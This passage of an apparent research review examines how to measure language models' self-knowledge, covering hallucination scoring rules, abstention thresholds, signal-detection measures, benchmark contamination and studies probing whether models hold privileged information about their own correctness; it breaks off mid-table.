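The three highest net scores, 67, 65 and 64, all belong to Fable 5.2 at different levels of reasoning effort. If Gemini 4 Carbon's net score was no higher than 64 at the setting with the 4% rate, its accuracy there was at most about 66%. Fable 5.2 gives more right answers than Gemini 4 Carbon, but also far more wrong ones.

Which model comes first depends on how the scores are weighted. Artificial Analysis' overall index of model ability uses accuracy and the non-hallucination rate (1 minus the hallucination rate) instead of the net score, and gives accuracy twice the weight. A model with a 4% hallucination rate would need an accuracy of about 68% to match Fable 5.2's net score, but only about 53% to match Fable 5.2's contribution to the index. This difference may matter for Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), which put that model first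 on AA-Omniscience in October, before the release of Fable 5.2.

### Why the two scores can disagree

Suppose two models each take a test of 100 questions.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 80 | 40 |
| Wrong answers | 10 | 5 |
| Abstentions | 10 | 55 |
| Accuracy on attempted questions | 89% | 89% |
| Net score | 70 | 35 |
| Hallucination rate | 50% | 8% |
| Score if each error costs 9 points | −10 | −5 |

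Model A has the better net score because it answers twice as many questions with the same accuracy. Model B has the lower hallucination rate, 5/60 compared with 10/20, mainly because its 55 abstentions make the denominator larger. If each error subtracts nine points, Model B also has the better net score, since 40 − 45 is −5 and 80 − 90 is −10, but a model that abstained on every question would score zero, which is higher than both.

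These totals don't show which model has better self-knowledge. If Model B had answered the 55 questions it declined, it might have got them all wrong or most of them right.

A model can even lower its hallucination rate by abstaining at random. Suppose a model answers all 100 questions and gets 60 right and 40 wrong. Its hallucination rate is 100%, because it never abstains. If it abstained on a random half of the questions, it would average 30 right answers, 20 wrong ones and 50 abstentions. Its hallucination rate would fall to 20/70, or 29%, without any self-knowledge. If it abstained on a random 90%, it would average 6 right answers and 4 wrong ones, for a rate of 4/94, or about 4%, as low as Gemini 4 Carbon's.

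Random abstention would reduce this model's net score from 20 to 10, and then to 2. The net score penalizes random abstention only for models that are right more than half the time. If a model with 30 right answers and 70 wrong ones abstained on half the questions at random, its net score would rise from −40 to −20. When AA-Omniscience launched, every model had an accuracy below 50%, so almost all of them could have raised their net scores by abstaining at random.

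Accuracy on attempted questions does not change when a model abstains at random. In the example, it stays at 60% whether the model answers 100 questions, 50 or 10. If accuracy rises as a model abstains more, the model is declining the questions it is more likely to get wrong. An evaluator can check for this by running the same model with prompts that encourage different amounts of caution.

### Choosing the cost of an error

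In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that ordinary accuracy scoring encourages guessing because a wrong answer earns the same score as an abstention. They propose telling the model a confidence threshold t and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each error. A right answer earns one point and an abstention earns none.

With this penalty, a model that has probability q of being right has an expected score of q − (1 − q) × t/(1 − t) for answering. This equals (q − t)/(1 − t), so the model gains by answering when q is above the threshold t and by abstaining when q is below it.

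| Confidence threshold | Cost of an error | Expected score for answering at 80% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.80 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.60 |
| 75% | 3 | 0.20 |
| 90% | 9 | −1.00 |

Ordinary accuracy corresponds to a threshold of 0%, AA-Omniscience's net score to 50%, and the nine-point penalty in the comparison of models A and B to 90%. Both models were right on 89% of the questions they attempted, just below the 90% threshold, so both scores were negative. Model B scored higher only because it answered fewer questions.

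Stating the threshold matters because a word like "confident" can mean many things. If a model takes it to mean 90% sure, it will abstain on questions where it has a 70% chance of being right, and each of those abstentions lowers its expected score by 0.4 points on AA-Omniscience's scale. This can happen even if the model's self-knowledge is excellent, because its threshold for answering doesn't match the scoring.

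For the same reason, changing the penalty after a test can be misleading. With a nine-point penalty, Fable 5.2's score would be about 79 − 9 × 12, or −29. A model told about this penalty beforehand might have abstained more often and earned a positive score.

Running the test at several thresholds gives a more direct check of self-knowledge. Suppose a model answers some questions when the threshold is 75% but abstains on them when it is 90%. If the model's confidence is accurate, between 75% and 90% of its answers to those questions should be right. If only half are right, the model is overconfident, even though it abstains more when the threshold rises.

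Meng and colleagues vary the reward for abstaining instead. Their weighted score gives a correct answer one point and a correct abstention λ points, then divides the total by the maximum possible. Qwen3.5-9B, Mistral and Qwen3-8B kept the top three places when λ was 0.5, 1 and 1.5. But Llama-3-8B beat Qwen2.5-3B at 0.5 and lost to it at 1. The two models' scores imply a tie at about 0.8. Unlike the threshold penalty, this method requires labels, because only abstentions on unknown questions earn the reward.

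### Separating discrimination from caution

Signal detection theory provides separate measures of how well a model discriminates between what it knows and what it doesn't, and of how readily it claims to know. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* used d′ for discrimination. The usual measure of caution is the criterion:

criterion = −[Φ<sup>−1</sup>(H) + Φ<sup>−1</sup>(F)]/2

H and F are again the shares of right and wrong answers for which the model said it knew the answer. A criterion of 0 means the model's threshold is midway between the two bell curves. A positive criterion means the model leans towards saying it doesn't know, and a negative one means it leans towards saying it does. The criteria in the table are calculated from the rates for the five models discussed earlier.

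| Model | Discrimination (d′) | Caution (criterion) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.2 | 0.94 | −1.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.68 | −1.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.95 | −0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.29 | 0.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B after training | 1.02 | 0.0 |

GPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 discriminate almost equally well between questions they can and can't answer, so Claude Sonnet 4.5 made fewer false claims to know an answer because it was more cautious in general. Training improved Qwen2.5-3B's discrimination and removed its strong tendency to answer no. A score based only on how often Qwen2.5-3B claimed to know the answer would not have shown the improvement in discrimination.

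Simpler measures can still mix how informative a model's signal is with where its threshold lies. In *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery*, Cacioli subtracted the rate at which a model withdrew right answers from the rate at which it withdrew wrong ones. Random withdrawal correctly gives a difference of zero, but the difference also depends on the threshold. In the earlier example with a d′ of 1, the abstention rates on unknown and known questions differed by 14 points at the low threshold and 34 at the high one, although the signal was equally informative. Gemini 3 Flash, which kept nearly all its answers, and DeepSeek R1, which withdrew nearly all of them, may therefore have scored badly partly because their thresholds were extreme.

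To calculate d′ from abstentions, an evaluator must know which of the declined questions the model would have got right. If Model B would have got 40 of its 55 declined questions right, it attempted 40 of the 80 questions it could answer and 5 of the 20 it could not, which gives a d′ of 0.67. If it would have got only 5 right, it attempted 40 of 45 and 5 of 55, which gives a d′ of 2.56. Its net score and hallucination rate are the same in both cases, so to tell them apart the evaluator would have to make the model answer the questions it declined.

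Even d′ for self-judgements is not fully independent of ability at the task, because a person who sees the evidence clearly usually has a better basis for confidence than someone who barely sees it. To allow for this, Maniscalco and Lau (2012) introduced meta-d′ in *A Signal Detection Theoretic Approach for Estimating Metacognitive Sensitivity from Confidence Ratings*. Psychologists call a judgement about the world type 1 and a judgement about whether that judgement was right type 2. In a two-choice task, meta-d′ is the type 1 d′ that an ideal observer would need to produce the observed confidence ratings.

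Dividing meta-d′ by type 1 d′ gives a measure of efficiency called the M-ratio. If two people both have a meta-d′ of 1, but their type 1 d′ values are 2 and 1, their M-ratios are 0.5 and 1. Their confidence is equally informative, but the less able person makes better use of the available evidence.

The M-ratio suits true-or-false questions and other two-option tests. An open question such as where Benedict is has thousands of possible answers, so there is no ordinary type 1 d′ to divide by. An evaluator could rewrite each question as a choice between two answers, but the model might recognize an answer it couldn't have recalled, and the test would then measure a different kind of knowledge. It may be simpler to keep the open questions and compare type 2 d′ or AUROC among models with similar accuracy.

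## When test questions enter the training data

Contamination means that a model's training data contains test questions, their answers or close copies of them. It raises the accuracy score of a model that has memorized the answers, but a memorized answer still counts as knowledge in a test of self-knowledge. A model that learned the capital of Toledo District from a leaked answer key knows it as well as one that learned it from an encyclopedia, so it should answer the question.

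Labels fixed in advance can become wrong when the model is trained further. Suppose an evaluator labels 40 questions unknown because they concern events after a model's cutoff, and the developer then trains the model on data that contains 10 of the answers. If the model learns those answers and has perfect self-knowledge, it will answer those 10 questions and abstain on the other 30. Its correct-abstention rate will be 75% under the old labels and 100% under new labels based on fresh samples of its answers. Contamination can therefore lower a self-knowledge score, although it normally raises an accuracy score.

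A model that has memorized a published question may answer it correctly only in that wording. The evaluator should therefore reword the question before drawing fresh samples, so that the label reflects whether the model knows the fact.

### Four routes

| What the training data contains | Label fixed in advance | Label from fresh samples | Effect on the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to "unknown" questions | Becomes wrong | Stays right | Right answers count as failures to abstain |
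| Names the evaluator invented | Stays right | Stays right | The names are no longer unfamiliar |
| Questions paired with "I don't know" | Stays right | Stays right | The model can abstain by recognizing the style |
| Popular trivia questions, many times over | Stays right | Stays right | Known questions become too easy to tell from unknown ones |

Answers can leak even if a developer deletes every test question from the training data. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) notes that paraphrases, fragments of solutions, discussions of the questions, and text generated by other models may remain. Any of these can teach a model the answer, and a search for exact copies would miss them all.

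Questions about invented names have no true answers to leak, but publishing them makes the names less obscure. Meng and colleagues released their questions together with every model's raw replies, including 189 in which Llama-3-8B answered a Zone D question instead of abstaining. A model that trains on this material could learn a false answer about the mural in Alderport and repeat it every time. An evaluator who labelled questions by agreement among answers would then count the false answer as knowledge. Even if the model learned no answer, the name might become familiar enough that the model stopped abstaining, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did when researchers activated its known-answer features. A page that describes Alderport as invented could instead teach the model to decline. Meng and colleagues ask anyone who redistributes the questions to keep them labelled as synthetic.

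The third route affects the model's judgement but leaves the labels intact. If a developer trains a model to reply "I don't know" to the questions in a published set, the model can learn what such questions look like. Meng and colleagues warn that models may learn to detect how Zone D was built, and they advise against reporting abstention on Zone D alone. This can happen even if the developer never trains on the test itself, because a classifier trained on KUQ's wording also works on SelfAware. New samples would not reveal the problem, since the model still doesn't know the answers. It would abstain on the right questions, but for a reason that doesn't apply to questions from users.

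Kirichenko and colleagues acknowledge a similar risk for AbstentionBench. All its data is public, so they expect that scores may rise over time as developers reuse the data and fit their models to its quirks.

Including popular trivia questions among the known ones can make a model look better at recognising what it knows. A model may have seen a TriviaQA question and its answer many times, on quiz sites and in copies of the dataset, while most facts it knows appeared only in passing. Suppose its internal signal follows a bell curve with standard deviation 1, centred at 0 for unknown questions, 1 for ordinary known facts and 3 for rehearsed ones. The AUROC is Φ(d/√2), where d is the distance between the centres for known and unknown questions and Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a point. It is 0.76 for ordinary facts and 0.98 for rehearsed ones. If half the known questions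 in a test are rehearsed, the AUROC will be 0.87, which overstates how well the model separates ordinary known facts from unknown ones, even if every label in the test is correct.

### Leaks and bad labels can look the same

When a model gives a good answer to a question labelled unknown, the label may have been wrong from the start. *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026) screened labels in AbstentionBench and flagged 17.2% of the KUQ labels and 11.1% of the SQuAD 2.0 labels as suspicious. Some of the KUQ questions marked for abstention are open-ended requests for analysis, where a sensible response would be a discussion with caveats. All four models tested gave a substantive answer to one of these questions. Other KUQ questions are labelled answerable, with only a narrow answer accepted, even though they leave out essential details. The SQuAD 2.0 writers tried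 to make answerable questions unanswerable by rewriting them, but sometimes failed.

An evaluator can tell the two explanations apart by testing a model whose training ended before the test set was published. If that model also answers well, a leak of the set can't be the reason.

### Comparing high-risk questions with low-risk ones

Meng and colleagues looked for signs of contamination in Know2Guess by tagging each answerable question as low, medium or high risk. The tags depend on the question's phrasing, how well known its subject is and how stereotyped its answer is. If leaks helped the models, accuracy should be higher on the high-risk questions.

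The groups also differ in other ways, so the team compared questions that matched on zone, domain and question type. Only ten questions in each group had a match, so a single question is worth 10 percentage points. The team also tried looser matching to get larger groups. The table shows accuracy before matching, then the high-risk group's lead over the low-risk group, in percentage points, under three kinds of matching.

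| Model | Low risk (194 questions) | High risk (531 questions) | All three matched (10 per group) | Domain only (105 per group) | Zone only (59 per group) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 33.5% | 44.8% | +10 | +11 | +19 |
| Qwen3-8B | 23.2% | 39.0% | 0 | +24 | +7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 45.4% | 46.7% | +10 | +9 | −10 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2-24B | 30.4% | 50.3% | −10 | +9 | +42 |
| FLAN-T5-XL | 45.4% | 1.9% | 0 | −3 | −80 |

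Mistral's result changes from −10 to +42 depending on the matching. FLAN-T5-XL, an older Google model, shows why. Of its 174 right answers, 156 were to commonsense questions and only 10 were to high-risk questions, so at least 146 of its right commonsense answers were outside the high-risk group. Its large gap therefore mainly reflects which risk group the commonsense questions fall into. Meng and colleagues also attribute the shifts in the overall results to the mix of questions, and say that the tags can't establish whether a model trained on a particular question.

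A larger matched sample would not fully solve this. Models should do better on well-known subjects whether or not the test leaked, and high-risk questions are defined partly by how well known their subjects are. The low-risk questions also come from published collections, so they may have leaked too. Because the comparison measures accuracy and leaves out Zone D, it can't show whether a model has become familiar with the invented names or learned to recognize their style.

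### Comparing public questions with private ones

A private set allows a cleaner comparison, because a model trained on the public questions should score higher on those than on the private ones. Jackson and colleagues published only 600 of the original 6,000 questions in AA-Omniscience. When Artificial Analysis launched version 1.1 in October 2026, it compared 86 models' net scores on the public and private questions. The correlation was 0.991, and scores on the public questions were 0.2 points lower on average.

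Both figures are needed. If every model had gained exactly 10 points from leaked public questions, the correlation would still have been perfect, but the average difference would have been 10. Together, the two figures rule out a large, widespread advantage on the public questions at launch.

These results don't rule out a leak that helped a few models. One model with a 20-point advantage would raise the average across 86 models by only 0.23 points. Even with a correlation of 0.991, models typically depart from the overall trend by about 13% of the standard deviation of the scores (√(1 − 0.991²) = 0.134). If that standard deviation were 25 points, a typical departure would be about 3 points, so a leak that raised one model's score by 3 points would not stand out.

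The timing also limits the result, because Artificial Analysis had replaced the old public questions and the models had probably had hardly any chance to train on the new ones. In addition, Jackson and colleagues chose the original version's public questions so that models' results on them would closely match results on the full set. If Artificial Analysis did the same for version 1.1, some of the agreement came from how the questions were chosen. The October figures are more useful as a baseline, because a gap that appears in later models' results would be evidence of a leak.

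If both the public and private questions leaked, there would be no gap between a model's scores on the two sets. To test a commercial model, an evaluator has to send the private questions to a company's servers, and the company could in principle keep them. The public and private questions also have the same style, so a model that had learned to abstain when it saw that style would abstain equally on both.

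A question may become saturated, or too easy, because models have learned more or because its answer has leaked. Removing saturated questions makes the test harder and probably reduces the share of questions with leaked answers, but it also discards the questions most likely to show a leak. Artificial Analysis notes that most models score lower on version 1.1 because the questions changed, so the drop does not measure past contamination.

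### Why a steady score after the cutoff proves little

Another common check compares a model's accuracy on material from before and after its training cutoff. If accuracy drops at the cutoff, researchers often conclude that the earlier questions leaked. But questions may have leaked even if there is no drop. In the 2026 version of *Test of Time*, Zhang, Dev and colleagues found that rewriting the questions can make a drop disappear.

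Zhang and colleagues started with 20,277 mathematics and physics papers from May 2023 through June 2025. They used o4-mini to turn theorems from 1,098 of the papers into 1,643 problems, each with a single answer and more than five steps of reasoning. They then tested eight models from DeepSeek, OpenAI, Google and Meta, with training cutoffs between October 2023 and January 2025. None did worse on physics problems from after its cutoff. Across both subjects, accuracy was on average 2.2 percentage points higher after the cutoff (95% confidence interval 0.6 to 3.8). The team can't fully explain the rise, but suggests that later papers may contain more trivial results.

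They then blanked out important terms in the abstracts of 400 of the papers and had three of the models fill them in. The table shows how accuracy changed after the cutoff, in percentage points.

| Model | Multi-step physics problems | Missing terms in abstracts |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | +3.7 | −0.7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | +5.1 | −2.3 |
| Llama 4 Scout | +2.5 | −1.5 |

These drops are small. Three other models showed larger drops, between 3.5 and 5.3 points, on abstracts from an earlier collection of mathematics papers. But the two formats test different abilities. A model that has read an abstract can more easily restore a missing word in it, but may find a long derivation just as hard even after reading the paper. So the lack of a drop may mean that reading the paper gave no advantage, rather than that rewording hid one.

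Two further experiments changed the wording of questions but kept the answers the same. In the first, o4-mini rewrote 400 programming problems from LiveCodeBench so that the same solutions still worked. GPT-4 and GPT-4o had shown a clear drop on the original problems, but it disappeared on the rewritten ones. In the second, o4-mini reworded multiple-choice questions about events listed on Wikipedia. GPT-4o mini's drop shrank from 7.6 points to 5.0, and GPT-4's drop of 1.0 became a rise of 2.8. These results support the claim about wording more directly, although the drop on the Wikipedia questions didn't disappear for every model.

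Finally, Zhang and colleagues used OLMo 2, whose training data is public, to study 40 papers it had trained on. They estimated how much each of 10,000 training documents, including the 40 papers, had influenced its answers. For fill-in-the-blank questions, the source paper was the most influential document 77.5% of the time, compared with 17.5% for problems written by o4-mini. Part of that difference is expected, because a blanked-out abstract repeats most of the source's words. The result still shows that a model can train on a question's source without leaving an obvious trace, and Zhang and colleagues say that finding no drop doesn't prove there was no contamination.

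For factual recall, a drop in scores after a model's training cutoff is also weak evidence of leaked test questions, because the model should know less about later events anyway.

### Defences and their costs

Keeping questions private protects against most accidental leaks. Models' replies need protection too, since they can contain both questions and answers. Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own evaluations, keeps automated crawlers out of its logs by making visitors solve a CAPTCHA. The main drawback of privacy is that outsiders can't check the labels. Nobody outside the KUQ team could have found its doubtful labels if the set had been private. A small public sample helps only partly, and Jackson and colleagues warn that theirs is too small to give reliable results for individual subjects.

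Meng and colleagues propose a compromise that combines a public set for development and auditing with a hidden test. The hidden test's maintainers would refresh it from recent sources and release it after a delay. Evaluators would report separate results for public, recently released and hidden questions.

New questions can replace leaked ones, and a program can easily generate invented names. Meng and colleagues published the code that built Zone D, so an evaluator could use it to produce names that no model has seen. Someone would still have to check that the names don't exist, and a classifier could still recognize their style, even in new templates. For over-rehearsed trivia, it is more useful to write new questions about real facts. Aijaz and colleagues, for example, had a model write questions from ordinary Wikipedia sentences. But the model that writes the questions can bias the test.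 GPT-5 wrote and revised the original AA-Omniscience questions, and Jackson and colleagues note that the wording might suit models from the same family.

Labelling the questions again for each model deals with leaked answers directly, but it takes many more replies and gives each model its own set of unknown questions. If one model has 300 unknown questions and another has 100 harder ones, their abstention rates aren't directly comparable. An evaluator can compare the models on the questions unknown to both, but that makes the test smaller.

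None of these measures shows whether a model learned to abstain from similar questions. To find out, an evaluator needs to know what abstention examples the developer used, where the questions came from and how the developer chose which ones to pair with "I don't know". Yang and colleagues gave this information for their fine-tuned Llama models, so anyone testing those models knows to use more than trivia questions. Meng and colleagues suggest that developers submit a statement about training data along with their results. But most leading developers don't release that data, so outsiders would have to trust the statement. Even a truthful statement could omit examples written by another model that had been trained on the test.

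## Self-knowledge or a sense of how hard a question is

Most people could guess that a language model will know the capital of France and won't know where Benedict is, without knowing anything about that particular model. A model might predict its own successes in the same way, by judging how obscure each question is. Suppose a model correctly answers 50 questions about famous people and gets 50 about obscure people wrong. Anyone who can tell the two groups apart could predict these results with an AUROC of 1. If the model also reached an AUROC of 1, that would show that it can tell the groups apart, but wouldn't be evidence of self-knowledge.

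A stricter test checks whether a model has privileged knowledge, meaning information in its internal states about its own correctness that another model could not get from reading the same question.

A sense of difficulty is often good enough for practical uses, such as deciding when to look something up. It fails when a model's knowledge is unusual. For example, if a developer trains a model on a company's internal records, those facts will still seem obscure, and a model that relied on difficulty would decline questions it could now answer.

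### How much the question reveals by itself

*Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (Seo, Lee and Yeo, 2025) measured how well a classifier could predict which questions Llama 3 8B would answer correctly, without using any information from Llama. The classifier's only input was the output of a sentence encoder, a small network that turns a question into a list of numbers. The encoder has 22.7 million parameters, enough to recognize topics but too few to store many facts. The classifier's AUROC was between 0.67 and 0.83 on six sets of questions.

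Topic explains part of this, since a model may be strong in science and weak in history. Format does too, because a guess between two options is right half the time.

On ParaRel, a set of short factual questions, a probe on Llama's activations scored 0.888, compared with 0.826 for the question-only classifier. When Seo and colleagues drew the training and test questions from different subject areas, the probe's score fell to 0.703 and the classifier's to 0.576. The probe's lead grew from 0.06 to 0.13, but much of its original score had come from recognizing subject areas.

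Llama's remaining lead over the tiny encoder may come from its greater knowledge of the world. The encoder can detect that a question is about film directors but not which directors are obscure, which Llama can. Seo and colleagues therefore go too far in treating the lead as the model's awareness of itself.

Popularity measures obscurity more directly, but the result depends on what the evaluator counts. In Aijaz and colleagues' experiments, the popularity of the subject's Wikipedia page predicted the labels poorly. *Popular but Wrong* (Ni, Bi and colleagues, 2025) compared three measures on questions about films, songs and basketball players: the popularity of the subject, the popularity of the answer, and the number of Wikipedia articles that mention both. The number of joint mentions correlated most strongly with whether models answered correctly. Many people may read an actor's page even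 though few articles mention where the actor went to school, so page popularity alone can make a hard question look easy.

### Two models with different training data

In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues tested the difficulty explanation with two 12-billion-parameter models of the same design. One had trained on four copies of a high-quality dataset, and the other on one copy mixed with a larger amount of lower-quality web text. They then trained each model to predict P(IK) from its own results on TriviaQA.

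Models A and B got many of the same questions right. The informative questions were the 650 that only A answered correctly and the 826 that only B did.

| Group of questions | Mean P(IK) given by A | Mean P(IK) given by B |
|---|---|---|
| The 650 that A alone answered correctly | 0.463 | 0.409 |
| The 826 that B alone answered correctly | 0.408 | 0.477 |

Each model gave the higher average to the questions it could answer itself. If both had used the same estimate of difficulty, they would have given the higher average to the same group of questions. The effect is small, at 5.5 points for A and 6.8 for B. Both models also gave an average below 0.5 to questions they had answered correctly.

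There is also an explanation that doesn't require privileged knowledge. Each model had trained on its own results, so model A could have learned that it does badly on, say, questions about sport. Another model could learn the same thing from A's results.

Kadavath and colleagues therefore trained each model on both sets of results. The table shows how well each then predicted which test questions A and B would get right.

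| Model making the prediction | AUROC for A's successes | AUROC for B's successes |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.863 | 0.846 |
| B | 0.863 | 0.872 |

B predicted its own successes better than A did, with a lead of 0.026, but A had no lead over B (0.000) in predicting A's successes. Results were similar on the questions where the two models differed. B may be a better predictor in general, which would add to its lead on its own successes and hide any advantage A has on A's. Averaging the two leads cancels this general difference and leaves an advantage of about 0.013 for a model predicting itself.

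### Models that predict each other

Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, ran the same kind of comparison on newer and larger models, using MMLU, a set of exam questions on many subjects. They fine-tuned each predictor on about 10,000 of a target model's past results and tested it on about 3,500 other questions. One version of the predictor saw only the question, and the other also saw the target's response.

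| Predictor | Target | AUROC, question only | AUROC, question and response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | Itself | 0.763 | 0.838 |
| Llama 3 70B | Qwen2.5-72B | 0.732 | 0.784 |
| Llama 3 70B | Itself | 0.747 | 0.788 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Llama 3 70B | 0.753 | 0.875 |

When the response was visible, Qwen judged whether Llama's answers were correct much more accurately than Llama did. Qwen is more accurate on MMLU (83.5% compared with 78.3%), so it can more often tell that an answer is wrong. This version mostly tests the ability to grade answers.

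In the question-only version, which is closer to P(IK), Qwen beat Llama by 0.031 at predicting Qwen's correctness, while Llama was 0.006 behind Qwen at predicting Llama's. Averaging the leads as before gives 0.012 for this pair, and 0.009 and 0.005 for two pairs of smaller models. Xiao and colleagues conclude that models have little or no privileged information about their own correctness. All three averages are positive, but differences this small could easily be noise with 3,500 test questions, so the data are as consistent with a tiny advantage as with none.

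Fine-tuning could have hidden an ability the models already had, so the team also compared five models without it. Qwen3-8B predicted each model's successes best, including its own. It predicted Gemma 3 4B's successes with an AUROC of 0.822, compared with 0.587 when Gemma predicted its own.

Training on other models' results helped a model predict its own successes. A copy of Qwen3-8B trained on the results of eight models, with their responses visible, predicted Qwen3-8B's successes with an AUROC of 0.867, compared with 0.835 for a copy trained only on Qwen3-8B's own results.

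*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) describes a similar pattern for behaviour in evaluations rather than factual recall. After reading a record of their past behaviour, models predicted how they would behave, and their predictions had a correlation of 0.19 with what they did. Claude Sonnet 4's predictions from the same records had a correlation of 0.28.

### Questions on which models disagree

*Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) argues that ordinary test sets can hide privileged knowledge. If two models usually succeed on the same questions, a signal that predicts one model's success also predicts the other's. The second model could then use information about its own memory to predict the first model's success as well as the first model can.

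The experiment used Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. Mintaka, TriviaQA and HotpotQA (without its supporting passages) tested factual knowledge, and MATH and GSM1K tested mathematics. For each target model, the researchers trained probes to predict which questions it would answer correctly. One probe used the target's own activations at the end of the question. Others used the activations of a different model, or of an embedding model, which turns text into numbers for tasks such as search. All the probes for a target were trained on the same labels, so any of them could learn, for example, that the target was weak on sport.

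Ashuach and colleagues compared the AUROC of the target model's own probe, averaged over layers, with that of the best outside probe. On the full sets of factual questions, Gemma had a small lead, while Llama and Qwen had essentially none. Gemma's activations were usually also the best outside predictor of the other models' results, so its lead may reflect generally better representations. No model had an advantage in mathematics.

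The models' results agreed on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematical ones, so the researchers looked separately at the questions that one model in a pair got right and the other got wrong. They tested the probes on these disagreements after training them on all the questions. They did not retrain them on the disagreements alone, because Llama is right on those questions exactly when Gemma is wrong. A probe retrained that way could use Gemma's activations to predict whether Gemma was right, then reverse the answer, which would predict Llama's success as accurately as Gemma's.

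The table shows the target's lead in AUROC over the best outside model. The outside models include a larger one, Qwen3-32B, which makes the comparison harder for the targets.

| Target | TriviaQA, all questions | TriviaQA, disagreements | HotpotQA, all questions | HotpotQA, disagreements | MATH, disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | +0.018 | +0.034 | +0.021 | +0.025 | −0.010 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.000 | +0.018 | −0.012 | +0.020 | −0.011 |
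| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.010 | +0.015 | −0.007 | +0.015 | −0.004 |

On factual disagreements, each target's own activations had a statistically significant advantage in all nine combinations of model and question set in the main comparison, and in seven of the nine after the researchers added Qwen3-32B. They found no such advantage on mathematics.

Ashuach and colleagues describe the factual gap as about 5% of the possible improvement. For example, if an outside probe has an AUROC of 0.50 and the target's own probe has 0.525, the gain is 0.025 out of a possible 0.50, or 5%. The actual difference in AUROC is only about 0.02 or 0.03.

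The factual gap was near zero in the early layers and became reliably positive about a quarter to two fifths of the way through the network. This fits the idea that the extra information comes from looking up stored facts, which differ between models. The difficulty of a mathematics problem may depend more on its structure, which any capable model can detect.

### What a disagreement set selects for

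A disagreement set contains only the facts that one model knows and the other doesn't, so it mostly excludes the easiest and hardest questions. It also lowers the score of a probe that relies on the other model's self-knowledge. Suppose Gemma's activations show whether Gemma will recall a fact. A probe trained on them to predict Llama's success will learn to predict success when Gemma recalls the fact, because the models usually agree. On the disagreement set, however, Llama is wrong whenever Gemma recalls the fact.

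Part of the gap may therefore arise because Gemma's activations mislead the outside probe. That would still be evidence of privileged knowledge, because the activations can mislead the probe this way only if they contain information specific to Gemma. But the gap doesn't measure how much an evaluator gains by reading a model's own activations on ordinary questions, which was about zero for Llama and Qwen.

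The probes also did poorly on these questions in absolute terms. The reported differences and percentages imply an AUROC of about 0.50 to 0.57 for the targets' own probes on factual disagreements, and 0.48 to 0.56 for the best outside probes. The targets' probes had learned to use difficulty in addition to any private signal, and difficulty is a poor guide to which of two models will be right. A probe that used only the private signal might do better. The gaps between the targets' own probes and the outside ones are also larger at the best layer, at 0.03 to 0.08, although choosing the best layer can exaggerate a difference.

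Grading errors can also create false disagreements between the models. The team took one greedy answer per factual question and checked whether it contained an accepted form of the right answer. If this check is wrong for 5% of each model's answers, independently, and the recorded results differ on 20% of questions, about 41% of those disagreements are grading errors. Such errors would pull every probe's score towards 0.5. They could also create a false advantage if a model's activations showed that it was about to phrase an answer in a way the check rejects. Drawing repeated samples and keeping only questions that one model nearly always gets right and the other nearly always gets wrong would remove many chance disagreements, but the rest would require a more careful grader.

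The researchers also replaced each question with a list of its names and nouns. Probes on the target model's activations kept between 54% and 75% of their above-chance performance on the factual sets, so much of what they detect is familiarity with the subject. This familiarity could reflect a general sense of how famous the subject is or the particular text this model was trained on, and only a comparison with other models can distinguish the two.

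### Comparing two answers to the same question

Another way to rule out difficulty is to compare a right and a wrong answer to the same question. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) did this with Ouro-RLTT, a model that runs its layers four times for each token. A probe read the first 48 tokens of the model's reasoning on logic problems and predicted, with an AUROC of 0.758, whether the final answer would be right. The test included only attempts that had not stated an answer by that point.

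On 1,164 further questions, simple features of the question combined with the model's token probabilities predicted success about as well as the probe did. But when the model had produced both a right and a wrong answer to a question, the probe scored the right one higher in 74% of 73 held-out pairs. The difficulty of the question can't explain that, because it is the same for both answers.

Ruling out difficulty still doesn't establish that a model has privileged knowledge. A separate language model that Kirin fine-tuned to read the same 48 tokens did about as well as the probe, so a lot of the information was in the visible text. The method also can't test P(IK), because a model's activations before it writes anything are the same for every attempt at a question.

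### Whether the model can use the signal

A probe's success doesn't show that the model uses the same information when it decides whether to answer or reports how sure it is.

*Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) tested models' self-knowledge through their choices in a game. A model could answer each question or pass it to a teammate whose past results it had seen. The aim was to get as many right as possible. Ackerman measured whether models kept the questions they had answered correctly in an earlier test, and controlled for topic, question length and other signs of difficulty. For some models, the controls included the model's own estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer.

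Many of the models chose the right questions to answer themselves more often than these signs of difficulty could explain, but the effect was weak. Across 17 models and four sets of questions, the highest partial correlation was 0.3, where 1 would be perfect. Some models were reluctant to delegate even to a teammate with a perfect record, so the score partly reflects their habits and may understate their self-knowledge. It may also overstate it, because the controls can't cover every sign that a question is hard.

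Evidence on stated confidence is also mixed. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (2026) suggests, based on experiments that altered models' activations, that a model evaluates its answer around the time it writes it and later draws on that evaluation to state a number. Stated confidence can therefore reflect a real internal state, but that state may not be a good guide to correctness. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026), stated confidence predicted whether a model would later stand by its answer or abstain much better than it predicted whether the answer was right. After the researchers removed what stated confidence shared with token probabilities, the remainder still predicted whether the model would stand by its answer or abstain, but it predicted correctness at close to chance.

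### Baselines for a sound test

An evaluator who wants to claim that a model has self-knowledge should compare its score with at least four baselines.

| Baseline | How to compute it | What it can explain |
|---|---|---|
| Constant guess | Give every question the same prediction | A high accuracy that comes from most questions having the same label |
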